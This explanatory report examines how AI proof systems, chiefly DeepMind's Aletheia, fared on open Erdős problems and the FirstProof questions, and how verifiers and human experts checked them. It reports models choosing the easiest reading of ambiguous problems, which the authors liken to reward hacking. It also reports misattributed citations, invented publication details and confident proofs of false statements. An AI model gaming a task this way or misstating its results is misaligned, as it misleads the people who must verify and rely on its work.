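The assumed *f* of 10 percent is thus reasonable for a good judge on contest problems but probably too low for the same judge on research problems, which makes the example optimistic. If *f* were 0.35 and nothing else changed, the agent would return a proof for 99 percent of the open problems, and only 5 percent of those proofs would be correct. Better models should lower *f* and also raise *p*, and raising *p* helps just as much.

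Whole papers may be even harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, the verifiers missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors. They also reported several other problems per paper that matched no known error, though some of those may have been real. A verifier that misses the known error may still reject the paper for another reason, but if that other fault is imaginary, the reviser has nothing useful to fix.

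### False statements and repairable errors

The statement to be proved in an open problem may be false, in which case *p* is zero and every accepted proof is wrong. With *f* = 0.1 and ten attempts, the agent would still return a proof 65 percent of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models given a false statement usually claim to prove it without noticing that it is false.

Judges can make the same mistake. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an exercise that asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models invented algebraic facts to prove it, such as that the polynomials in two variables *x* and *y* form a principal ideal domain, which would mean that a single polynomial could generate the same ideal as *x* and *y* together. Nearly every leading AI judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

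How many accepted proofs count as wrong also depends on the standard of correctness. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. In each one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if any step was wrong, and all 11 preprints would fail by that rule. But the preprints' main conclusions held after revision, so most mathematicians would probably regard them as correct papers that needed corrections.

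## The 700 Erdős problems and the errors the verifier let through

DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems is the largest published test of what Aletheia's verifier accepts. The problems came from a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023 to collect Erdős's scattered questions and track which had been solved. In January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved.

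Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bloom as explaining that "open" on this site means only that he personally knows of no paper with a solution. An answer to an open problem may therefore be new mathematics, or it may repeat a result published decades ago that nobody connected with Erdős. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

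### The run and the human review

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia the 700 problems then marked as open. They didn't have enough experts to read 700 solutions, so they relied on the verifier to filter them. Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions.

People then reviewed the 212 candidates in two stages. First, mathematicians who mostly worked in other fields went through them quickly to narrow them to a number that a few specialists could handle, accepting that some of their judgements might be wrong. By 21 December, 27 candidates were left. Specialists then checked these carefully, and asked outside experts when they knew a solution was correct but couldn't tell whether it was new.

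| Final judgement | Responses | Share of the 200 gradable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended reading | 13 | 6.5% |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 | not included |

The 50 and the 13 together are the 63 responses that Feng and colleagues call technically correct. The true number of good solutions could be a little higher than 13, because a non-specialist reading quickly may have rejected a sound proof. Nobody graded the drafts that the verifier rejected, so we don't know how many of those were correct. The run therefore measures how often an approved proof was right, but not how many of the 700 problems Aletheia could have solved.

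Aletheia's conditional accuracy on the Erdős problems was 31.5 percent counting every valid proof, compared with over 82 percent on the PhD-level exercises. But the verifier may not have been much worse. On the exercises, Aletheia returned a wrong solution to nearly a fifth of the problems it failed to solve. On the Erdős problems, it returned a flawed proof for 137 of the 625 that remain after excluding the 63 valid proofs and 12 ambiguous responses, or about 22 percent. The rates are close even though the Erdős run used a weaker base model. The main difference was that correct drafts were much rarer, so a proof the verifier approved was less likely to be correct, as the acceptance formula in the previous section predicts.

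A specialist checking all 200 gradable responses would have read about 15 for each one that answered the intended question. Feng and colleagues emphasised these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims about AI accelerating science usually cite only successes and leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching the literature.

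### Four classes of result

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 good solutions into four classes.

| Class | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Found the first known answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found its own solution, and people later found one in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
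| Literature identification | Found that a published result already solved the problem | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

DeepMind claims novelty only for its solutions to Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051. Other accounts, including one by Jiang and colleagues in July 2026, report five new solutions and eight known ones. Those figures come from the first version of the Erdős paper, which also counted the solution to Problem 935 as new.

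After that version appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's website, pointed out that the part of 935 Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025. It starts from consecutive numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, in which every prime factor appears at least twice. Feng and colleagues reclassified 935 on 5 February, and the split has been four and nine since then. The revised main paper and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) both use the new split.

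The count of new solutions had already fallen from nine to five before publication, each time because somebody found an earlier result rather than an error in a proof.

Three of the four remaining solutions are fairly simple. The proof for 652, a question about distances between points in the plane, follows almost directly from a published theorem. In 654, Erdős asked whether, among *n* points with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no by placing the points on the two coordinate axes, in mirror-image pairs. A point on one axis is equally far from both members of each pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than 3*n*/4 different distances. For 1040, Aletheia gave two sets with the same value for one geometric measure but different values for another, which answered the first of the problem's two questions.

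Feng and colleagues rate the significance of AI results from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). They rated the results on Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 at 0, the level of a contest problem or a PhD student's exercise, and the result on problem 1051 at 1, for minor novelty.

### Erdős-1051

In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham considered increasing sequences of positive whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … and the sum of the fractions 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁). They asked whether a sequence that grows fast enough must give an irrational sum, meaning one that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

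Slow growth isn't enough. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, the sum is 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …, which is exactly 1. Erdős and Graham proposed the condition

lim inf *a*ₙ^(1/2ⁿ) > 1.

This means that, for some number *c* greater than 1, *a*ₙ is eventually always at least *c*^(2ⁿ). The exponent doubles at every step, so this lower bound roughly doubles in number of digits. For example, the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where *a*ₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), satisfies the condition.

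Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum equals *p*/*q* and derives a contradiction. Let *P*ₙ be the product of *a*₁ through *a*ₙ, and let *R*ₙ be the rest of the sum, starting from 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁). Multiplying the whole sum by *qP*ₙ gives a whole number, and so does multiplying any fraction before *R*ₙ by *qP*ₙ, because *P*ₙ contains both factors of that fraction's denominator. So *qP*ₙ*R*ₙ is also a whole number, and since it is positive, it is at least 1.

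In the example, *P*₃ is 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 and *R*₃ is about 1/16,777,216. Their product is about 1/1,024, so *q* must be at least about 1,024. One step later, *q* must be at least about 262,000. This lower bound keeps growing, so no fixed *q* can satisfy it at every step, and the sum is irrational.

The same comparison works whenever *a*ₙ stays close to *L*^(2ⁿ) for some *L* greater than 1. Then *P*ₙ is roughly *L*^(2·2ⁿ) and *R*ₙ is roughly 1/*L*^(3·2ⁿ), so their product shrinks towards zero.

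Erdős and Graham's condition sets only a minimum rate of growth, so a sequence could grow steadily for a while and then jump, and the estimate of *P*ₙ would no longer hold. Aletheia ruled this out by again using the assumption that the sum is rational. Because *qP*ₙ*R*ₙ is at least 1, *P*ₙ₊₁ can be at most a constant times *P*ₙ². This forces *a*ₙ^(1/2ⁿ) to approach a single limit *L*, and the growth condition makes *L* greater than 1. Comparing the sizes of *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ then gives *L*² ≥ *L*³, which is impossible.

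Feng and colleagues ranked this solution highest partly because mathematicians had published work on closely related problems without fully solving this one. They also found no earlier proof that seemed to have directly inspired Aletheia's, although its main idea, looking at the tail of a series and applying a criterion often attributed to Kurt Mahler, is classical. They tentatively called the solution an early example of an AI system solving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem of mild wider interest, but did not think it was enough for a research paper by itself.

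### The generalisation of Erdős-1051

The original output used some rough estimates, so a stronger theorem was clearly possible. *Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much growth is necessary.

A rough calculation gives the answer. Replace the 2 in the growth condition with a number *c*, so that log *a*ₙ grows in proportion to *c*ⁿ. The logarithm of *P*ₙ is then proportional to about *c*ⁿ · *c*/(*c* − 1), and the logarithm of *a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁ to *c*ⁿ · (1 + *c*). The proof needs the second quantity to be larger. They are equal when

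*c*/(*c* − 1) = 1 + *c*, or *c*² = *c* + 1.

The positive solution is the golden ratio, φ ≈ 1.618. With *c* = 2, the two sides of the first equation are 2 and 3, so the original condition required more growth than necessary.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the sum is irrational whenever *a*ₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to infinity. They also showed that this threshold is sharp. For every *C* greater than 1, there is a sequence for which *a*ₙ^(1/φⁿ) tends to *C* and the sum is rational.

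After Aletheia solved the original problem, the mathematicians extended the result to products of any number of consecutive terms. When they asked for an interesting generalisation, Deep Think proposed giving each factor its own exponent. Barreto and colleagues write that Deep Think and Aletheia jointly proved this version, but according to the interaction card in the main paper, Deep Think supplied "non-rigorous heuristics" and the mathematicians completed a rigorous proof. The mathematicians also found the counterexamples, weakened the assumptions further and wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues classify the work as publishable research by people and AI together, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than the original solution.

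### Misread problems

Fifty of the 63 valid proofs answered questions that Erdős did not mean to ask. A proof based on this kind of misreading can be free of mistakes and so pass the verifier.

Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's website, and it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. For example, it confused two kinds of convolution, an operation that combines two functions *f* and *g*. The additive convolution at 6 is the sum of *f*(*a*)*g*(*b*) over pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Both are standard, but a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

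When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that it wasn't the intended one. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing the intended task.

The loop would favour easy readings even if the generator didn't. Suppose the generator correctly proves a problem's trivial reading 90 percent of the time and its intended reading 2 percent of the time. If it picks a reading at random for each draft and the verifier approves only valid proofs, about 98 percent of the approved proofs will be for the trivial reading. Making the verifier stricter about logic wouldn't change this.

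Sometimes the published problem was itself wrong. Erdős-75 concerns a graph, a network of points with lines between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give any two points joined by a line different colours. Erdős asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which, for any ε > 0, every large enough finite set of *n* points contains more than *n*^(1 − ε) points with no lines between them.

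Aletheia solved the problem as stated with a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any *n* points need at most about log log *n* colours. At least one colour must then cover about *n*/log log *n* points, which is more than the problem requires.

Outside experts later told Feng and colleagues that the intended problem also required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Erdős stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper but incorrectly in a 1995 one, and Bloom's website accurately copied the 1995 version. A verifier could have caught the error only by comparing several of Erdős's papers. The solution is not among the 13.

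The credited solution to 654 is a borderline case. In earlier papers, Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out a construction that places all the points on two axes. Aletheia mentioned this stricter version and answered it incorrectly. Feng and colleagues still counted it as a partial solution because Erdős later posed the problem without the extra condition.

Giving Aletheia the website's definitions would be an easy way to prevent some misreadings. Telling the verifier that a problem has been open for decades might also help, since a three-line proof would then look suspicious. But the same information could make the generator perform worse. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who tried GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little headway when it recognized a problem as unsolved. They got better results by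 leading it to treat the problem as easier than it was. A scaffold could give this information only to the verifier, but DeepMind does not report trying this.

### Misused citations

In a misused citation, the source exists but doesn't contain the result that the proof takes from it. Feng and colleagues give an example from a problem about the divisors of a number. When the divisors are listed in order, some neighbouring pairs have no common factor above 1. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and there are three such pairs, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The problem is to determine whether, for almost all numbers, the count of these pairs becomes arbitrarily large compared with the number of different prime factors.

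The model's answer relied on a "classical result" that it attributed to a 1976 paper by Galambos. The model stated that, for almost all numbers, every prime factor after some fixed position is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The paper exists and is about prime divisors, but it doesn't contain this result. A verifier that checked only the title and author would have missed the error.

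One of the four credited solutions contained a bad citation. The proof for Problem 652 needs an upper limit on how many times points in a given set can lie on circles in another set. Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but Feng and colleagues could not find such a theorem. A 1998 paper by the same pair contains a similar one with different exponents. Aletheia used the exponents 2/3 and 2/3, which the 1998 theorem gives for curves determined by two points, such as straight lines. A circle is determined by three points, so the correct exponents are 3/5 and 4/5.

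The proof still answers the question despite the wrong exponents, because Erdős asked only whether a certain quantity grows without limit as a number *k* increases. The wrong exponents imply that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *k*, while the correct ones guarantee only the fourth root, but either is enough to answer yes. If Erdős had asked for a lower bound on the rate of growth, the same mistake could have invalidated the answer.

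The mistake in the second part of Problem 1040 did matter, because Aletheia cited a real 2025 paper as a complete answer when it answers the question only under extra assumptions. In Problem 1105, Aletheia cited the right result but invented publication details for a paper that was still unpublished. That error doesn't affect the mathematics, but it would mislead a reader looking for the paper.

### What search and Python fixed

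Web search and training in tool use made invented papers much rarer, but misused citations are harder to catch. A quick search can confirm that a paper exists, whereas checking a cited theorem requires the agent to obtain the full text, find the statement and verify that every assumption holds in the new setting. Some of the older literature is also hard to search, including many of Erdős's papers, which are available as scanned images.

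Feng and colleagues still regard hallucination as a common failure, but search changed the typical error from one that anyone could catch by looking up the reference to one that takes a mathematician to catch.

Feng and colleagues suggest that Python helped so little with calculation errors because Gemini was already good at the calculations involved, and that further improvement may need more specialised tools than ordinary code. Running code also wouldn't reveal most of the errors described in the Erdős paper, such as a missing assumption in a theorem or a misunderstanding of which kind of convolution Erdős meant.

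Code is more useful for checking specific examples. Erdős-397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, the numbers in the middle of every second row of Pascal's triangle. It asks whether products of different coefficients are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. In the first, the coefficients numbered 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those numbered 2, 6 and 49. A short program can confirm this instantly, but it can't detect that the solution is already known.

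### Known results without attribution

Aletheia's solution to Problem 397 was essentially the same as a solution to a problem from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test. In a forum discussion of the test, one user had called the problem "too easy". Aletheia may have found the solution independently, or its base model may have learned it in training. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism", because the model would be reproducing somebody's work without credit or any sign that it was doing so.

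Feng and colleagues searched the logs of the rediscovered solutions to check that Aletheia had not copied a published solution. This can rule out that it copied one during the run, but not that it reproduced one from its training data. The most suspicious case is Erdős-1089, which asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the paper's sequel, which has almost the same title, in its thinking tokens. Feng and colleagues consider unconscious plagiarism very likely in this case.

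Problem 935 is the best evidence that Aletheia rediscovered a solution on its own. Van Doorn posted his construction after the base model's training data ended, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. It could still have learned the technique from older work, since experts know the argument well.

Finding the earliest source can take a long time. Problem 659 asks for a set of points with few different distances overall but at least three among any four points. Feng and colleagues found a similar construction in a 2014 blog post. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 659*, a page in its collection of formally stated conjectures, now describes a solution on a different grid of points and traces that construction to a 2006 paper by Moree and Osburn.

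Aletheia's literature search helped correct one false claim of novelty. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any person had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. Feng and colleagues write that their team was able to make this correction because Aletheia had already found the paper.

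They also think it highly plausible that people had found all the apparently new solutions years earlier but never published them because the results seemed too minor. No one can confirm this, but it fits how simple most of the solutions are. They judge that the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems, which had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### What a verifier can check

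The errors in the Erdős run depended on different kinds of information, and only some of it was in the proof.

| What to check | What the checker needs | What happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each step is valid | The proof and enough mathematical skill | 137 flawed responses passed |
| Whether the proof answers the intended question | Definitions, the original papers and sometimes an expert | 50 valid proofs of unintended statements passed |
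| Whether the citations are accurate | The full text of each source | A credited solution misquoted a theorem |
| Whether the result is new | As much of the literature as possible, including remarks and blog posts | The count of new solutions fell from nine to four |

Checking logical validity is the natural job of a verifier, and a better model or more inference-time compute can improve it. But if the verifier had rejected every logically flawed response, 63 valid proofs would have remained, and only 13 of them (about 21 percent) would have answered the intended question. If it had instead caught every misreading but still passed the flawed proofs, 150 responses would have remained, and the same 13 (about 9 percent) would have been valid answers to the intended question. Catching every logical flaw would have helped more, but neither improvement would have been enough by itself.

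A verifier can judge a problem's intent and check citations only if it has the right documents. Better access to them would help, although a case like Problem 75 may still need someone who knows the subject. No search can prove that a result is new, because the search may have missed an earlier one, so any count of new solutions is an upper limit.

Human experts had the same difficulty. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions, not whether the proofs were correct. Formal proofs would not have removed the need for either check.

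### What has happened since

Of the four credited solutions, the one to Problem 1051 has had the most influence. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051* lists the problem as solved by Aletheia and notes the later extension. Barreto translated the original proof into Lean. Mehmet Mars Seven announced a GPT-5.2 Pro solution to 652 while Feng and colleagues were still writing their paper, and that solution used a more recent theorem than Aletheia's did. Aletheia's correct answers to 654 and 1040 cover only part of what Erdős asked.

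Other AI systems soon solved more Erdős problems. By August 2026, Bloom's database listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised how many of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models rather than from company laboratories. Price ran a loop much like Aletheia's by hand. He asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh instance check it, and repeated this until he had something that seemed to work. He lacked the mathematical training to verify the results himself, so he and Barreto still had to find mathematicians who could.

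*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the Erdős problems that AI solved around January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model resolved a harder one by disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. On DeepMind's scale, the result is at least two levels above Aletheia's solution to problem 1051.

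Many of the remaining problems are very hard for AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 open problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem and required formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the 68, or about two problems.

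## The FirstProof problems and the eigenweights paper

Many of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems were already in the literature. For FirstProof, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. Each question in *First Proof* (2026) has a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including one with web access.

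Most of the questions are lemmas, intermediate steps in longer papers. Problem 6 is one of the easier ones to state. It asks whether there is a constant *c* such that every network of *n* points contains at least *c*ε*n* points whose connections to each other make up, in a precise sense, at most a fraction ε of the whole network.

The organisers did not regard the set as a benchmark, because ten questions are too few and they had no marking scheme. They had first tested about 20 candidate questions on public models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer. They did not drop a question just because a model could solve it. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved Problems 9 and 10 in these tests. They also note that a sketch of the solution to Problem 1 was available online, though Aletheia returned nothing for that problem.

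### The two runs

DeepMind ran Aletheia on two base models and pasted in the organisers' text unchanged. Run A used the February 2026 model and run B the January one.

| Problem | Field | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | No solution | No solution |
| 2 | Representation theory | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | No solution | Rejected by the outer filter |
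| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | No solution | No solution |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | No solution | No solution |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Correct |

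Both runs answered the same six problems. Run A was right on four of them and run B on five, counting the disputed Problem 8. Taking the better solution to each problem gives the six out of ten that DeepMind reported.

Counted separately, nine of the 12 answers were correct, a conditional accuracy of 75 percent, or 67 percent without Problem 8. This is much higher than the 31.5 percent on the Erdős problems. Both the model and the scaffold had improved since December, but the FirstProof questions, unlike the Erdős problems, were also known to have short proofs.

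The best-of-two result requires someone to choose between the two runs, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to do so. They emailed their first choices to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, and all six held up. But their ratings in that email implied a best-of-two result of only five solved problems, because they thought both solutions to Problem 7 were probably wrong.

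They had rated nine of the 12 solutions by then, and later changed three of those ratings. Run A's solution to Problem 8 went from correct to inadequate. Run B's solution to Problem 7 and run A's solution to Problem 10 went from incorrect to correct. The Problem 10 rating changed because an expert's verdict had been miscommunicated.

Run B's mistake on Problem 5 resembles the misreadings in the Erdős run. The problem concerns the "slice filtration", a way of sorting certain objects in topology into layers. Aletheia used an old meaning of the term. The graders classed this as a misinterpretation and did not check the proof further.

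Problem 10 is to find an efficient way to fit a model to a large table with missing entries. Run A's solution was better than the problem required. It uses a calculation done once at the start, so that the amount of computation in each later step no longer depends on the number of known entries. Two of the researchers, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, got an equally efficient method from the public version of Deep Think with much less compute, but they had to sample its outputs and join the best parts by hand.

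### What the filter changed

DeepMind passed Aletheia's 13 solutions through a filter prompt, which changed the outcome for three of them. It rejected run B's solution to Problem 3, which Aletheia's own verifier had approved. It also marked run A's solutions to Problems 5 and 7 as fixable and rewrote them. Experts judged the solution to Problem 5 correct and the one to Problem 7 critically flawed.

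The filter passed the other ten solutions as correct, including run A's solution to Problem 8 and run B's solution to Problem 5, both of which the experts rejected. If the solution to Problem 3 was wrong, the filter caught one of the four bad solutions that the agent had approved.

### What "correct" meant

Feng and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions", within the normal range of peer review. They got opinions on each problem from at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and asked more people when the first graders were unsure. The organisers did not grade the solutions. For Problems 2 and 5, the report's summary table gives four out of four experts in favour, but its text gives three out of three.

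Problem 8 shows how much depends on the word "minor". It concerns a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, with four faces meeting at every corner. A symplectic form ω assigns a signed area to each pair of vectors, and the faces are Lagrangian, which means ω is zero on each of them. The problem is whether the surface can always be smoothed while staying Lagrangian.

Run B answered yes, and its argument starts with a neat observation. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ be the directions of the edges at a corner point, in order. Neighbouring edges border the same face, so

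ω(*r*₁, *r*₂) = ω(*r*₂, *r*₃) = ω(*r*₃, *r*₄) = ω(*r*₄, *r*₁) = 0.

Suppose the four directions span the whole space. If ω(*r*₁, *r*₃) were also zero, ω would be zero for *r*₁ paired with every vector, which is impossible for a symplectic form. By the same reasoning, ω(*r*₂, *r*₄) is nonzero. The corner point therefore splits into two ordinary bends, one in the plane of *r*₁ and *r*₃ and the other in the plane of *r*₂ and *r*₄, and each can be rounded separately.

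The proof then has to join the rounded corner points along the edges, and the experts disagreed about this step. Three of the four specialists and two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields accepted the proof. The other two considered it incomplete because the joining step lacked detail. None of the seven said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of the last two steps vague. They essentially agreed about the mathematics but not about whether filling in those steps was a minor revision.

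### Problem 7 and the limits of the verifier

Problem 7 was the hardest of the six that Aletheia answered. It concerns manifolds, which are spaces that look flat up close, such as the surface of a doughnut. A manifold's fundamental group describes the different kinds of loop in it, and its universal cover is the space produced by unrolling those loops, as a doughnut's surface unrolls into a plane. The group in the problem is a uniform lattice in a semisimple Lie group, a type that is important in geometry, and it contains an element γ of order two, an operation that cancels itself when repeated. The problem is to determine whether this group can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold without boundary whose universal cover has no holes that calculations with rational numbers can detect.

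The answer is no. If such a manifold existed, γ would act on the universal cover and move every point. Run A tried to derive a contradiction from the Euler characteristic, which for a solid's surface is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. An octahedron gives 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. Swapping opposite points moves every point and pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces, so all three numbers are even, as is the total. The universal cover in Problem 7 has no such holes, so its Euler characteristic is 1. Since 1 is odd, γ seems impossible.

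But the pairing argument works only for a space made of finitely many pieces, and this universal cover needs infinitely many. The argument fails, for example, for an infinite-dimensional sphere, although that is not the kind of space in Problem 7. The sphere can be built from two pieces in each dimension, so the count is 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 + …, which has no definite value. Its Euler characteristic is 1 when calculated from its holes instead, yet swapping opposite points moves every point.

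Feng and colleagues found that both of Run A's arguments relied on this rule without the finiteness condition it needs. The organisers' comments on the problem mention the same fallacy. Aletheia's verifier approved the solution anyway. The outer filter then rated the core approach as sound and rewrote the proof, which was still wrong. Adding detail can't repair a proof like this, just as it couldn't have repaired the false claim about primes of the form 4*k* + 1.

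The error is also hard for other AI checkers to find. Sun found that GPT-5.4 had trouble stating a precise disproof, because counterexamples are scarce online. A checker can easily object to something harmless instead, such as the assumption that the Lie group is linear, which specialists take for granted in this problem. To test whether his own agent could find the real error, Sun removed the second argument and stated the linearity assumption explicitly, which made the task easier than the one Aletheia's verifier had faced.

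Run B took a different approach. It compared the supposed manifold with a standard space on which the same group acts. After replacing the group with a smaller one that has no elements of finite order, it obtained a map from one closed manifold, *M*₀, to another, *X*₀. The degree *D* of the map counts how many times *M*₀ wraps around *X*₀, with signs for direction. The proof then reaches two incompatible conclusions:

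- *D* is even, because γ leaves some point of *X*₀ where it is but moves every point of *M*₀.
- *D* is 1 or −1, by an argument that uses a theorem of Gennadi Kasparov.

All three experts accepted this proof. The problem had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the FirstProof organisers, who later solved it with two colleagues. Feng and colleagues consider Aletheia's solution different enough from the one by Weinberger's team to deserve a separate paper.

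Every FirstProof solution took more compute than the Erdős-1051 solution, although the comparison is rough because the base models differ. Problem 7 took about ten times as much as anything before it. Run B's solution arrived too late for the team to check before the deadline, and they guessed that it was wrong because earlier solutions of that complexity usually had been. The verifier had approved both the flawed proof and the valid one, so its approval did not help the team choose between them.

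### OpenAI's attempt

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said its solutions to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its solution to Problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the solutions to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

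Aletheia and OpenAI's model therefore solved eight of the ten problems between them. Only Aletheia solved Problems 2, 7 and 8, only OpenAI's model solved 4 and 6, and neither solved 1 or 3. Researchers at the software company Cursor also produced a solution to Problem 6 without human help.

OpenAI's process involved more human guidance. Its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, so different problems went to different versions of it. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

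The two companies' scores are therefore hard to compare. DeepMind's process was stricter about human help, but it benefited from a second run and an expert choice between the two runs. The clearest difference is the number of wrong answers. Aletheia left four problems unanswered, while OpenAI published ten attempts, about half of which seem to have been right, and mathematicians had to work out which ones were correct.

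### The later rounds

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the first round left the organisers with solutions that were nearly impossible to check and doubts about how much people had helped. For the second round, in June 2026, they ran every system themselves and recruited 30 specialists to referee the anonymous solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems and four systems, all of which had to use publicly available models. This rule excluded Aletheia, according to a Chinese news report, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026).

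The organisers also distinguished minor from major revisions more clearly. A gap was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. Under this rule, the graders of Problem 8 would at least have been applying the same standard.

The later rounds matter for Aletheia because they compared scaffolds with a similar base model given a single prompt. ProofCouncil, built mainly by researchers at ETH Zürich, has several models review and improve a solution. First Proof (2026) reported the October results.

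| Round | System | Main base model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | One prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June 2026 | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October 2026 | One prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
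| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 | about $2,000 |

In June, ProofCouncil solved one more problem than a single prompt did, at about 27 times the cost. Technical errors stopped it from answering a problem that the single prompt solved, so without them it might have solved two more than the single prompt. UCLA's scaffold cost more than ProofCouncil but solved no more problems than the single prompt. Technical faults also affected the Momus run.

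ProofCouncil led by two problems in October, at about 52 times the cost. This supports DeepMind's view that a scaffold can improve a strong model's results, though each system had only one try at each problem. ProofCouncil also uses models from several companies, so its lead may come partly from their different strengths. None of these scaffolds is Aletheia, and the comparison does not show how well a single prompt would do with as much compute as a scaffold.

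The June referee reports describe errors that a verifier should look for. AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". On a problem in metric geometry, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that does not contain it. Several solutions to another problem followed a published proof so closely that they reused its labels, and two of them did not cite it, which would have led to an accusation of plagiarism against a human author.

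ProofCouncil proved a result about a random process by a new method, which gave a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

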